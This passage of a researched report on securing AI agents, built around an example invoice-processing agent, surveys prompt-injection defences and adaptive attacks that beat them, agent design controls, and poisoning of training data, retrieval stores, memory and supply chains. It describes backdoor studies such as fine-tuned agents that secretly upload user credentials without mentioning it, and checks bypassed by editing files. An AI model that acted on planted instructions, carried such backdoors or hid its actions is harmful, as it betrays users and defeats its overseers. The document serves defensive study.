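Model developers can also train a model to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user over anything in a document. StruQ and MetaSecAlign generated examples of injected instructions and trained models to resist them. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. This training requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents its model depends on the supplier to do it. The trained model may also ignore instructions it should follow, such as the steps in a manual that a user asks it to carry out.

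### Published defences against attackers who adapt

A test with fixed attacks measures how well a defence stops texts written earlier, usually to fool a different system. A real attacker whose email fails can rewrite it and try again. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who do this.

The researchers kept to each defence's original test where they could and sometimes added another. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed. The attack program proposed a text, received a score for how well it worked, and used the score to improve the next one. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences.

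Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks did far better:

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
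| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The two remaining defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly guard against jailbreaks. Attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time, respectively. Because the tests differed, these numbers cannot be used to rank the defences. PIGuard, at 71%, would not necessarily protect the invoice agent better than MetaSecAlign, for instance.

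Human contestants, as a group, succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem either.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email lacks. For example, the automated search had access to the detector's confidence scores for each text it tested, while someone who emails the invoice agent may never learn whether the message arrived. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict what share of hostile emails would succeed. But an attacker can often buy the same assistant or detector and practise on it in private, and the contestants succeeded with only limited information about the systems they attacked.

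Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors because they are easy to install and they block unsophisticated attacks. A company could reasonably use one to reduce the number of hostile emails that reach its agent, but having a detector would not justify letting the agent release payments.

### Whether newer models resist better

Developers have also been making the models themselves more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a March 2026 paper from the security company Gray Swan AI, describes a public contest that tested 13 leading models. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer.

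The participants succeeded against every model, with 8,648 successes in total, or about 3% of attempts. The success rate was lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Both companies have since released newer models, which the contest did not cover.

These rates are far lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured success differently. The contest divided successes by all attempts, including every failed draft, while Nasr and colleagues let an attack improve through many drafts before judging whether it had worked. The lower rates therefore do not show that models became more resistant between the two studies.

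An attack attempt on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as likely to succeed as one on Claude Opus 4.5, so susceptibility varies between LLMs. This supports the reply to David C that failure rates can fall a long way even without a guarantee. It is weaker evidence of progress over time, because the two models come from different companies and differ in more than age.

Other results from the contest favour David C. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. According to the paper, this suggests a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. But 95 published attacks that had worked against Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed on every closed model in the contest.

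Even a success rate of 0.5% offers limited protection, because an attacker can send hundreds of emails at almost no cost. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts against the most resistant model, and after eight against the least resistant. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and a burst of strange emails may alert the security team. The invoice company would benefit from a more resistant model, but it would also have to limit what the agent can do when an email succeeds.

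## How can an agent be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

A company that can't stop every injection can still limit the harm from those that succeed. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson argued that security has to be built on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls on what the AI can access, decide and do. Those controls have to run in ordinary software outside the model, because the model can follow an injected instruction instead of a rule in its system prompt.

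Excessive agency, third on OWASP's 2026 list, is a design fault that exists before any attack. The invoice agent would have excessive permissions if its account could edit supplier records, an unnecessary tool if it could email any address, and too much autonomy if it could release a payment without a clerk's approval.

*Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs from OpenAI, which sells agents, recommends working out the most serious action an agent can complete before an independent person or system has to make another decision. Its example is also an invoice agent, which notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. No attacker is involved, and if the supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, the payment would pass a permission check, even though nobody asked the agent to commit the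 company to a new contract.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

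A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in the same session should not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta took the idea partly from Willison's "lethal trifecta", a warning about the same combination.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read untrusted messages (A), access private data (B) and send messages freely (C), so the designer can stop it by removing any one of these. If the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, it never receives the instructions. If it runs in a test environment, it has no real data to send. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the data can't reach the attacker.

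It is hard to know which properties a system has. Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send emails, so a designer might have thought it lacked property C, yet the EchoLeak attack got data out through an image. A team applying the rule has to count every route by which data can leave, including those that nobody built for that purpose.

An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it might search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Text from the web stays in the context and may still distort the agent's answer, but the agent can no longer send the files anywhere.

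Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and it leaves many risks uncovered. An agent that reads only trusted text can still delete a database by mistake. A company can also misjudge which text to trust, for example when a criminal has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. And some useful agents need all three properties. The invoice agent must read strangers' emails, look up confidential prices and draft payments to be of any use. The company must either have a clerk check everything or divide the work so that the model reading the emails cannot act.

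### CaMeL: plan first, read later

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes a system called CaMeL. It builds on Willison's 2023 suggestion to divide the work between two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL version of the invoice agent to prepare a payment for the latest invoice.

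1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and a description of the available tools. It does not receive the email. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that lists the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result under a name, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number.
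4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies, which are short Python functions.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
email  = read_latest_invoice()
fields = quarantined_model("Find the order number and amount", email)
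order  = get_order(fields.order_number)
if fields.amount == order.amount:
    draft_payment(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
```

White text in the email telling the agent to skip the order check now has little effect, because the planning model wrote the check into its program before anyone opened the email. The quarantined model may still follow the white text, but it can only return a wrong order number or amount. At worst, the program drafts a payment for the wrong order, to a supplier already on file.

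If the planning model had instead written `fields.account_number` in the last line, the program would have run exactly as planned and drafted a payment to whatever account the email named. The labels make it possible to prevent this because they record that the account number came from an email. A policy that accepts only account numbers from the supplier records would block the call, but someone at the company has to write that policy.

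CaMeL has other gaps. An outsider can't add a step to the program but can influence which of its branches runs, for example by sending an invoice whose amount matches the order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also discusses a labelling flaw that Garby and colleagues found. For example, a program might set `urgent` to "no" and change it to "yes" if the sender of an email asks for speed. If the sender doesn't ask, `urgent` stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the email.

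### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark measures an agent's usefulness as well as its security. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office (40 tasks), the messaging service Slack (21), travel booking (20) and banking (16). It also has 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in its setting gives 949 attack cases. The agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts and files, so the software can check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

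Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran CaMeL independently on the banking, Slack and travel tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of them without protection and 40.4% with CaMeL. It completed 11 of the 20 travel tasks either way, but on Slack it fell from 20 of 21 tasks to 5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures under CaMeL to fixing the plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected in a message, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its planning model wrote in advance. In some cases, an attacker would exploit the same ability that CaMeL removes. For example, one Slack task asks the agent to carry out everything on a web page's to-do list, so the page's text would determine the agent's actions.

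Ma and colleagues also compared CaMeL with less strict defences, using attacks that an LLM rewrote after each failure. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to fool:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Detector that screens incoming text | 44% | 28.0% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls to those the request needs | 63% | 7.7% |
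| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls and has an LLM look for conflicting instructions | 49% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user | 60% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and labels values | 26% | Below 1% |

Progent and ROPE seem to offer a better trade-off between security and task completion than CaMeL here, though Ma helped design ROPE. Progent's small effect on task completion did not carry over to three sets of more open-ended tasks, on which GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with Progent and to 43.3% with ROPE. A company would have to measure the drop in completion on its own tasks.

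The risk also rises as the user's request leaves more to outside content. Without a defence, the benchmark's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user gave every detail. The rate was 63.9% when the user named the action but left details to outside content, as in "pay the bill in this file", which is roughly what the invoice agent does. It was 87.5% when outside content determined the action.

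CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to describe the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code for results it hasn't seen. CaMeL was also significantly slower than lightweight filters in *ToolFence* (2026), partly because it writes whole programs.

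The same strong models have less to gain from CaMeL on standard tests. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the fixed attacks succeeded against unprotected Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases and never against GPT-5.5. For such models, CaMeL is useful for protecting against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. There is good reason to expect such attacks, because people broke every model they tried in the public contest described earlier.

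### Rules for sequences of actions

A permission system usually checks one action at a time. It may allow the invoice agent to look up a supplier's prices, because the agent needs them, and to send emails, because it sometimes has to ask about a missing order number. The agent can then look up one supplier's prices and email them to a competitor, although each step was permitted.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose policies that take the earlier steps into account. Before each action, software outside the agent calculates:

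π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path (the steps taken so far), *s*\* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. An ordinary permission is a simple case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It gives 0 if the action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it isn't.

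One of their example policies guards against data theft. If the proposed action sends data outside, the score is the highest sensitivity level the agent has read so far divided by the highest level on the scale. If the company rates data from 0 to 4 and supplier prices are level 3, an email to an outsider scores 0 before the agent reads any sensitive data and 0.75 after it reads the prices. Another policy uses the shared record to stop information from passing between two departments through two agents.

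The software combines the scores of all policies:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

It then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses for a correction or a person's approval. The company tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit it has chosen. If limiting violations were the only aim, the best policy would be to block everything.

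The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. Many small scores can also block a harmless email, because 20 policies that each score 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Some of them work at the company Kyvvu, and they acknowledge that its product treats the scores as severity ratings because nobody has the data to calibrate them as probabilities. They expect most real policies to be yes-or-no rules. A rule such as "no outside email after reading supplier prices" needs no probability, and a clerk can understand why it blocked an email.

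Such rules work only if every action passes through the software that enforces them. An agent that can write and run its own code might bypass this software by contacting the mail server directly, so the company has to run that code in an environment that blocks direct access to the server. If the enforcement software fails, the agents should stop.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing permission software can't easily do this job because it treats each request separately and can only allow or deny it. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, wants such software to also be able to narrow an agent's permissions, change an action's details or undo an action. In a trial implementation, each decision took a few millionths of a second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Nobody has yet tested the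 full design with live agents.

### A common place to attach the rules

A company may run agents from several suppliers, and each may offer a different way to intercept an action, or none. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines a common way to do this. At points called hooks, an agent's software pauses before an action and sends the details to a separate program, called a guardian agent. According to Pillar Security, a contributor to the standard that sells AI security, version 0.1.0 sends the tool, its inputs, the agent's identity and the earlier conversation. The guardian agent can permit, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask about it.

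ACS began in May 2026 as an independent open-source project, with a promise on Business Wire that no single company would control it. TechIntelPro named two people from the security company Zenity among the project's coordinators. OWASP announced in September that it had taken over the standard. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials and a similar purpose, so a buyer should check which "ACS" a product supports.

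The standard defines how to ask whether an action is allowed, but the company still has to write the rules for what is allowed. It also has to choose what kind of program to use as the guardian, since another LLM may be fooled by the same injected text as the agent.

### Identity, credentials and delegation

If the invoice agent logs in as a clerk, it can do everything the clerk can do, and the logs won't show which of them did what. OpenAI therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity and recording the person it acts for. When a clerk starts a task, the company's login system issues a credential for that task. The agent's software exchanges it for narrower ones, each valid for a short time and for one system, and keeps them outside the model's context.

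The payment system then checks every request itself, including who is acting, for whom and for what task, and whether the amount is within the limit. An injected email can still cause the model to send a different request, but the payment system will reject any request outside the task.

Short-lived credentials limit agents less than people because agents work faster. If a credential lasts five minutes and an agent makes ten calls a second, it can make 3,000 calls after the company decides to withdraw access. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites work by Parakhin on credentials that expire after a set number of uses. With a limit of 20 uses, the agent can make at most 20 calls, however fast it works. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a credential valid in another system, so security staff need to cancel the agent's credentials as well as stop the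 agent.

Authority becomes harder to follow when one agent gives work to another. Tallam's five-plane design allows the last agent in a chain only the permissions that everyone before it also had:

permissions of the last agent = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

Each *C* is the set of things that one person or agent in the chain may do, and ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. Suppose a clerk can read orders and draft payments, and the invoice agent passes a question to a research agent that can read orders and browse the web. While working on that question, the research agent can read orders but can't browse, because the clerk's permissions don't include browsing. A company would probably have to add some permissions to the start of the chain to get work done.

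Limiting permissions does not stop instructions from passing between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outsider, then asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

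The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to make the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. On the team version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 36.1% of cases without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the remedy. On the industrial tasks, the remedy lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

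Some problems would remain even if nobody could trick a model. Tallam points out that two data sets may be harmless separately but reveal a secret when an agent combines them. An employee may also lose access to a file while an agent is halfway through a report based on it. Neither problem has a standard solution.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper from February, proposes a project to show how companies can identify agents, limit and delegate their access, log their actions and track where their data came from. The project would build on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. It would cover agents inside a company but not unknown agents from elsewhere. The paper is a request for advice and sets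 no requirements. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk on November 10 about NIST's next steps.

NIST asks how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Planning before reading partly helps, because if the planning model lists the steps in advance, the login system can issue credentials for those steps alone. This is less useful the more the agent has to choose its steps as it goes.

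### The invoice agent, redesigned

The table applies these controls to the invoice agent. Most of them run outside the model, in the payment system or the login system.

| Control | Attack it stops or limits | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| A model without tools reads the email and returns only an order number and an amount | Hidden text that tells the agent to skip the order check or use another tool | Help with unusual invoices, such as one that covers several orders |
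| The bank account comes from the supplier record, which the agent can't edit | An invoice with a criminal's account number | Automatic handling when a supplier really changes banks |
| The agent's credential covers one invoice and allows one draft | Attempts to look up other suppliers' prices or draft a series of payments | Simple set-up, and any job that needs to compare many orders |
| The payment system compares the amount with the order and refuses to pay twice | Inflated and duplicate invoices | Automatic handling of part deliveries and agreed price changes |
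| After reading prices, the agent can send outside emails only with fixed wording | Theft of prices by email | The ability to explain a discrepancy to a supplier |
| The software stops after a set number of steps | An email that sends the agent into an endless loop | Completion of some complicated invoices |

Some fraud would still succeed. A supplier could bill the correct amount for goods it never delivered, and a criminal could persuade a clerk to change the supplier record. Both frauds worked before there was an agent, and the company's older defences, such as checking deliveries, still apply.

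The redesigned agent also has much less freedom to decide what to do. The steps for a routine invoice never change, so a developer could write the five-line program once and remove the planning model, leaving an LLM only to read the emails. That is probably the right choice for this task, because the company mainly wanted to stop typing order numbers. A company that wants an assistant to sort out any problem a supplier raises can't restrict it so tightly, and will have to rely more on people to approve its actions.

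### Why human approval weakens as requests multiply

If the company receives 600 invoices a day and a clerk needs two minutes to compare each draft payment properly with its order, checking them all would take 20 hours. At 15 seconds each, it would take two and a half hours, but the clerk could do little more than glance at the screen. If one invoice in 50,000 is fraudulent, a clerk who approves everything unread would go about four months between mistakes, and so would have no day-to-day incentive to look more closely.

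Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its own rule can fail. Kaptein and colleagues add that an approval request may come too late, because the agent may already have read data it shouldn't have. An attacker can also lead an agent through a series of harmless-looking steps, so that a reviewer who sees only the last one finds it reasonable. Kaptein and colleagues don't measure how quickly reviewers' attention declines, so a company can't use their work to calculate a safe number of approval requests.

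Having another model approve actions would avoid reviewer fatigue, but that model could still make mistakes. Tallam cites an evaluation of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In deliberately ambiguous situations, the system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the check, because the agent carried them out by editing files.

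Approval works better when ordinary software handles the clear cases first. Tallam also describes Chen's protocol for delegating authority to agents, under which 79.5% of actions went ahead automatically, software blocked 14.4%, and people decided the remaining 6.1%. If the clerk had to review 6.1% of the 600 invoices, that would be about 37, which would take a little over an hour at two minutes each.

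The clerk also needs the right information. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the system it would change and where any money or data would go. For a new bank account, the screen should show the old and new account numbers side by side and the source of the new one. The clerk should then call the supplier on the phone number already on file, because an attacker who wrote the email could have put a false phone number in it too.

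## How do attackers tamper with the data and models a company relies on?

The redesigned invoice agent takes each bank account from the supplier record because a stranger's email can't change that record. This protection fails if somebody has already altered the record. An injected email usually affects only the task in which the agent reads it, but tampering changes something the company stores and reuses, so it can affect many tasks long after the attack.

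| Point of entry | What an attacker might do at the invoice company | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Add examples that teach the model to accept any invoice with a particular footer | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Documents used in retrieval | Edit the internal page on payment rules | Until someone corrects the page and the search index |
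| An agent's stored memory | Get the agent to record that one supplier's invoices need no order check | Until someone deletes the note |
| Third-party models, libraries and tool connectors | Publish a model with a backdoor, or put malicious code in a software update | Until someone removes the component and everything it installed |

### The 250-document study

Developers train an LLM in stages. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from public websites. Post-training turns the result into an assistant. A company can then fine-tune the assistant by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Few companies pretrain their own LLMs, so most depend on whatever text their supplier collected.

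Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

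Researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text, normally 20 tokens per parameter. In each run, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. If the backdoor worked, the trigger would make the model produce gibberish.

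To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 passages. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents were a tiny part of what the largest model read:

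250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, about 20 times their share of the largest model's, but the attack was no more reliable. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

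The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without any post-training. The test is good evidence that adding clean data doesn't dilute a simple backdoor. It is much weaker evidence that 250 documents could make an assistant steal data, because producing random text after a rare word is easy to learn. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch to German. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

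### Whether harmful backdoors need more documents

In August 2026, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautioned that nobody had shown that a 250-document attack could plant a complex data-theft routine in a leading model. Two months later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program by poisoning only the pretraining data. They then trained the models as command-line agents on clean data.

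Two design choices made the attack stronger. First, the most effective documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain situation calls for running the command, rather than imitating conversations in which an assistant runs it. One looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair. Second, the researchers tried an ordinary trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic", as well as a rare string of punctuation. An attacker would have to place the rare string where the agent will read it, but the path is already in the company's own files.

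With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the prose documents gave these results after post-training:

| Model size | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each model had 32 tries at every task, and the attack counted as a success if any try produced a malicious command, so the success rate for a single try is lower. On ordinary tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced such a command. They also scored as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a company could not identify them by comparing benchmark scores.

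However, the 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the attack's success rate with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single training runs. A small number of documents could therefore plant a dangerous behaviour, but not reliably. The researchers did not test this reduction with the file-path trigger.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of AI threats, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions, would cost about $60. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments on public web pages. They estimated the chance that a poisoned comment would reach the training data as

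*P*(page accepts comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, so websites' defences against bots could lower the rate. Some developers have an LLM rewrite web text before training. In one test, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

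The two studies of pretraining had opposite results on model size. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over another, and post-training removed more of the effect from larger models. In their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, a shift of 19 percentage points shrank to under 3. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models retained more of the effect. The difference may come from the trigger that Hu and colleagues used. Ordinary post-training can correct a general preference, but it rarely includes the trigger, so it has little chance to correct the behaviour the trigger sets off. Neither group trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

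### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A company has more control over fine-tuning because it can choose the examples. The attacker here could be an employee, a contractor who labels data, or the publisher of an already fine-tuned model.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) played the role of a model's publisher. They wrote about 9,000 conversations in which an agent does programming tasks, and made two copies of each. In the poisoned copy, the system date was 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The agent's reply was the same in both copies. After fine-tuning on these conversations, the agents made the extra call on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026, and in the main test they never mentioned it. A model without this fine-tuning, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of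 the time.

They then varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data over 161 training runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and most attempts needed about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the threshold was three times the 250 documents in the pretraining study. The number needed seems to depend on the behaviour the attacker wants to implant, so a company can't treat 250 as a safety limit.

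Unexpectedly, clean examples also taught the agents to upload credentials only when the trigger was present. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often uploaded credentials on ordinary requests too, which would make the backdoor easy to notice.

In November, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning data can teach a model a behaviour that appears nowhere in the data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the fine-tuning data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

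Their explanation uses a simple regression. Suppose two features of an example can each contribute to the unwanted trait:

trait = *a* × (number task) + *b* × (the name Michael)

In the poisoned lists, both features are always present, so the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task and leave *b* small. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, so they push *a* towards zero and make *b* large. A later question from Michael about the weather involves no number task, so the model's answer depends only on *b*.

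The method needs clean data in the same format as the poison, and several of the experiments used fairly small models. Even so, it undermines the obvious check of fine-tuning a spare model on a contractor's examples alone. If the invoice company did this, the spare model could behave perfectly, and the backdoor could appear only when staff combined those examples with the company's own.

### Retrieval poisoning

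An attacker can poison a document store without any model training. Someone who can edit the invoice company's internal wiki might write that invoices under €5,000 no longer need an order number. When a clerk asks the company's assistant about the rules, the assistant retrieves the page and repeats the claim. A filter that looks for instructions to an AI may miss the page, since it contains only a false statement.

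For this to work, the retriever has to select the planted document, and the model has to base its answer on it and not on a genuine one:

*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(used in the answer, given that it was retrieved)

A page can meet both conditions if it opens with the clerk's likely question, so that it resembles the query, and then gives a confident false answer. Copying the style of an official policy helps with the second condition. Genuine pages on the same subject make both conditions less likely to be met, because they take up places in the results and contradict the false page.

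*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that PoisonedRAG, an older attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), five planted passages changed the model's answer to the one the attacker wanted on 90 of 100 questions. When the researchers removed passages to find out how many the attack needed, a single planted passage was enough in 91 of the 92 cases where the model gave the attacker's answer.

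*TRIS* (2026) found much less success with one planted document per question. The attack failed every time with one, but succeeded 47% of the time with two and 66% with five. The system retrieved 50 documents for each question, so a single false one competed with many others. This may explain part of the difference, though the two studies also used different attacks and set-ups. The paper's proposed filter kept the success rate at 10% or less.

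These rates are for questions the attacker chose in advance, with the attacker's text already in the store. Getting the text in may be the hardest part for an outsider, but it was easy in the EchoLeak attack described earlier because Copilot searched the employee's incoming email along with company files.

Some detectors look for the same suspicious answer in several retrieved documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tested one such detector and found that it was less accurate when fewer documents had been planted. An attacker may therefore plant only one document to avoid this kind of detection, even if the attack is then less likely to work. A company can respond by restricting who may edit its most important pages. For example, if only the finance director's staff can edit the payment rules page, the assistant can answer questions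 about those rules from that page alone.

### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If a supplier claims by email that "head office has approved our invoices without order numbers", the invoice agent might save this as a fact about the supplier. Weeks later, it would retrieve the note in a new session, without the original email that might have raised suspicion. The Rule of Two, which limits what an agent can do in one session, can fail to stop this attack because the agent reads the untrusted text in one session and makes the payment in another.

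Stored memory is harder to supervise than a wiki because the agent writes it and people seldom read it. Each note should be labelled with the email or person it came from. The software can then keep notes from outsiders out of payment decisions, much as CaMeL tracks the source of a value within one task. Preferences such as a clerk's favourite report format can stay in memory, but bank details and approval rules belong in a controlled database.

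### Model files and packages that carry code

Besides carrying a backdoor, a model file can run malicious code on the computer that opens it. Developers have long saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add a command to those instructions, and the computer runs it while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

Safer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading the file doesn't run a program. However, some models come with separate Python files, and a company that lets its software run them again risks running an attacker's code. A safe format also doesn't stop attackers from tampering with the numbers, so the SilentCall agents would upload credentials just as reliably if they were loaded from a safetensors file.

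Software libraries and tool connectors are programs. A connector links an agent to an outside service such as email, and it often holds the password or token for that service. It also supplies text to the model, including a description of what each tool does. A malicious update could therefore steal the password or token, or add instructions to the agent's context.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free library that lets applications connect to LLMs from different suppliers through one interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site Python programmers install packages from. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that the library normally gets more than 95 million downloads a month.

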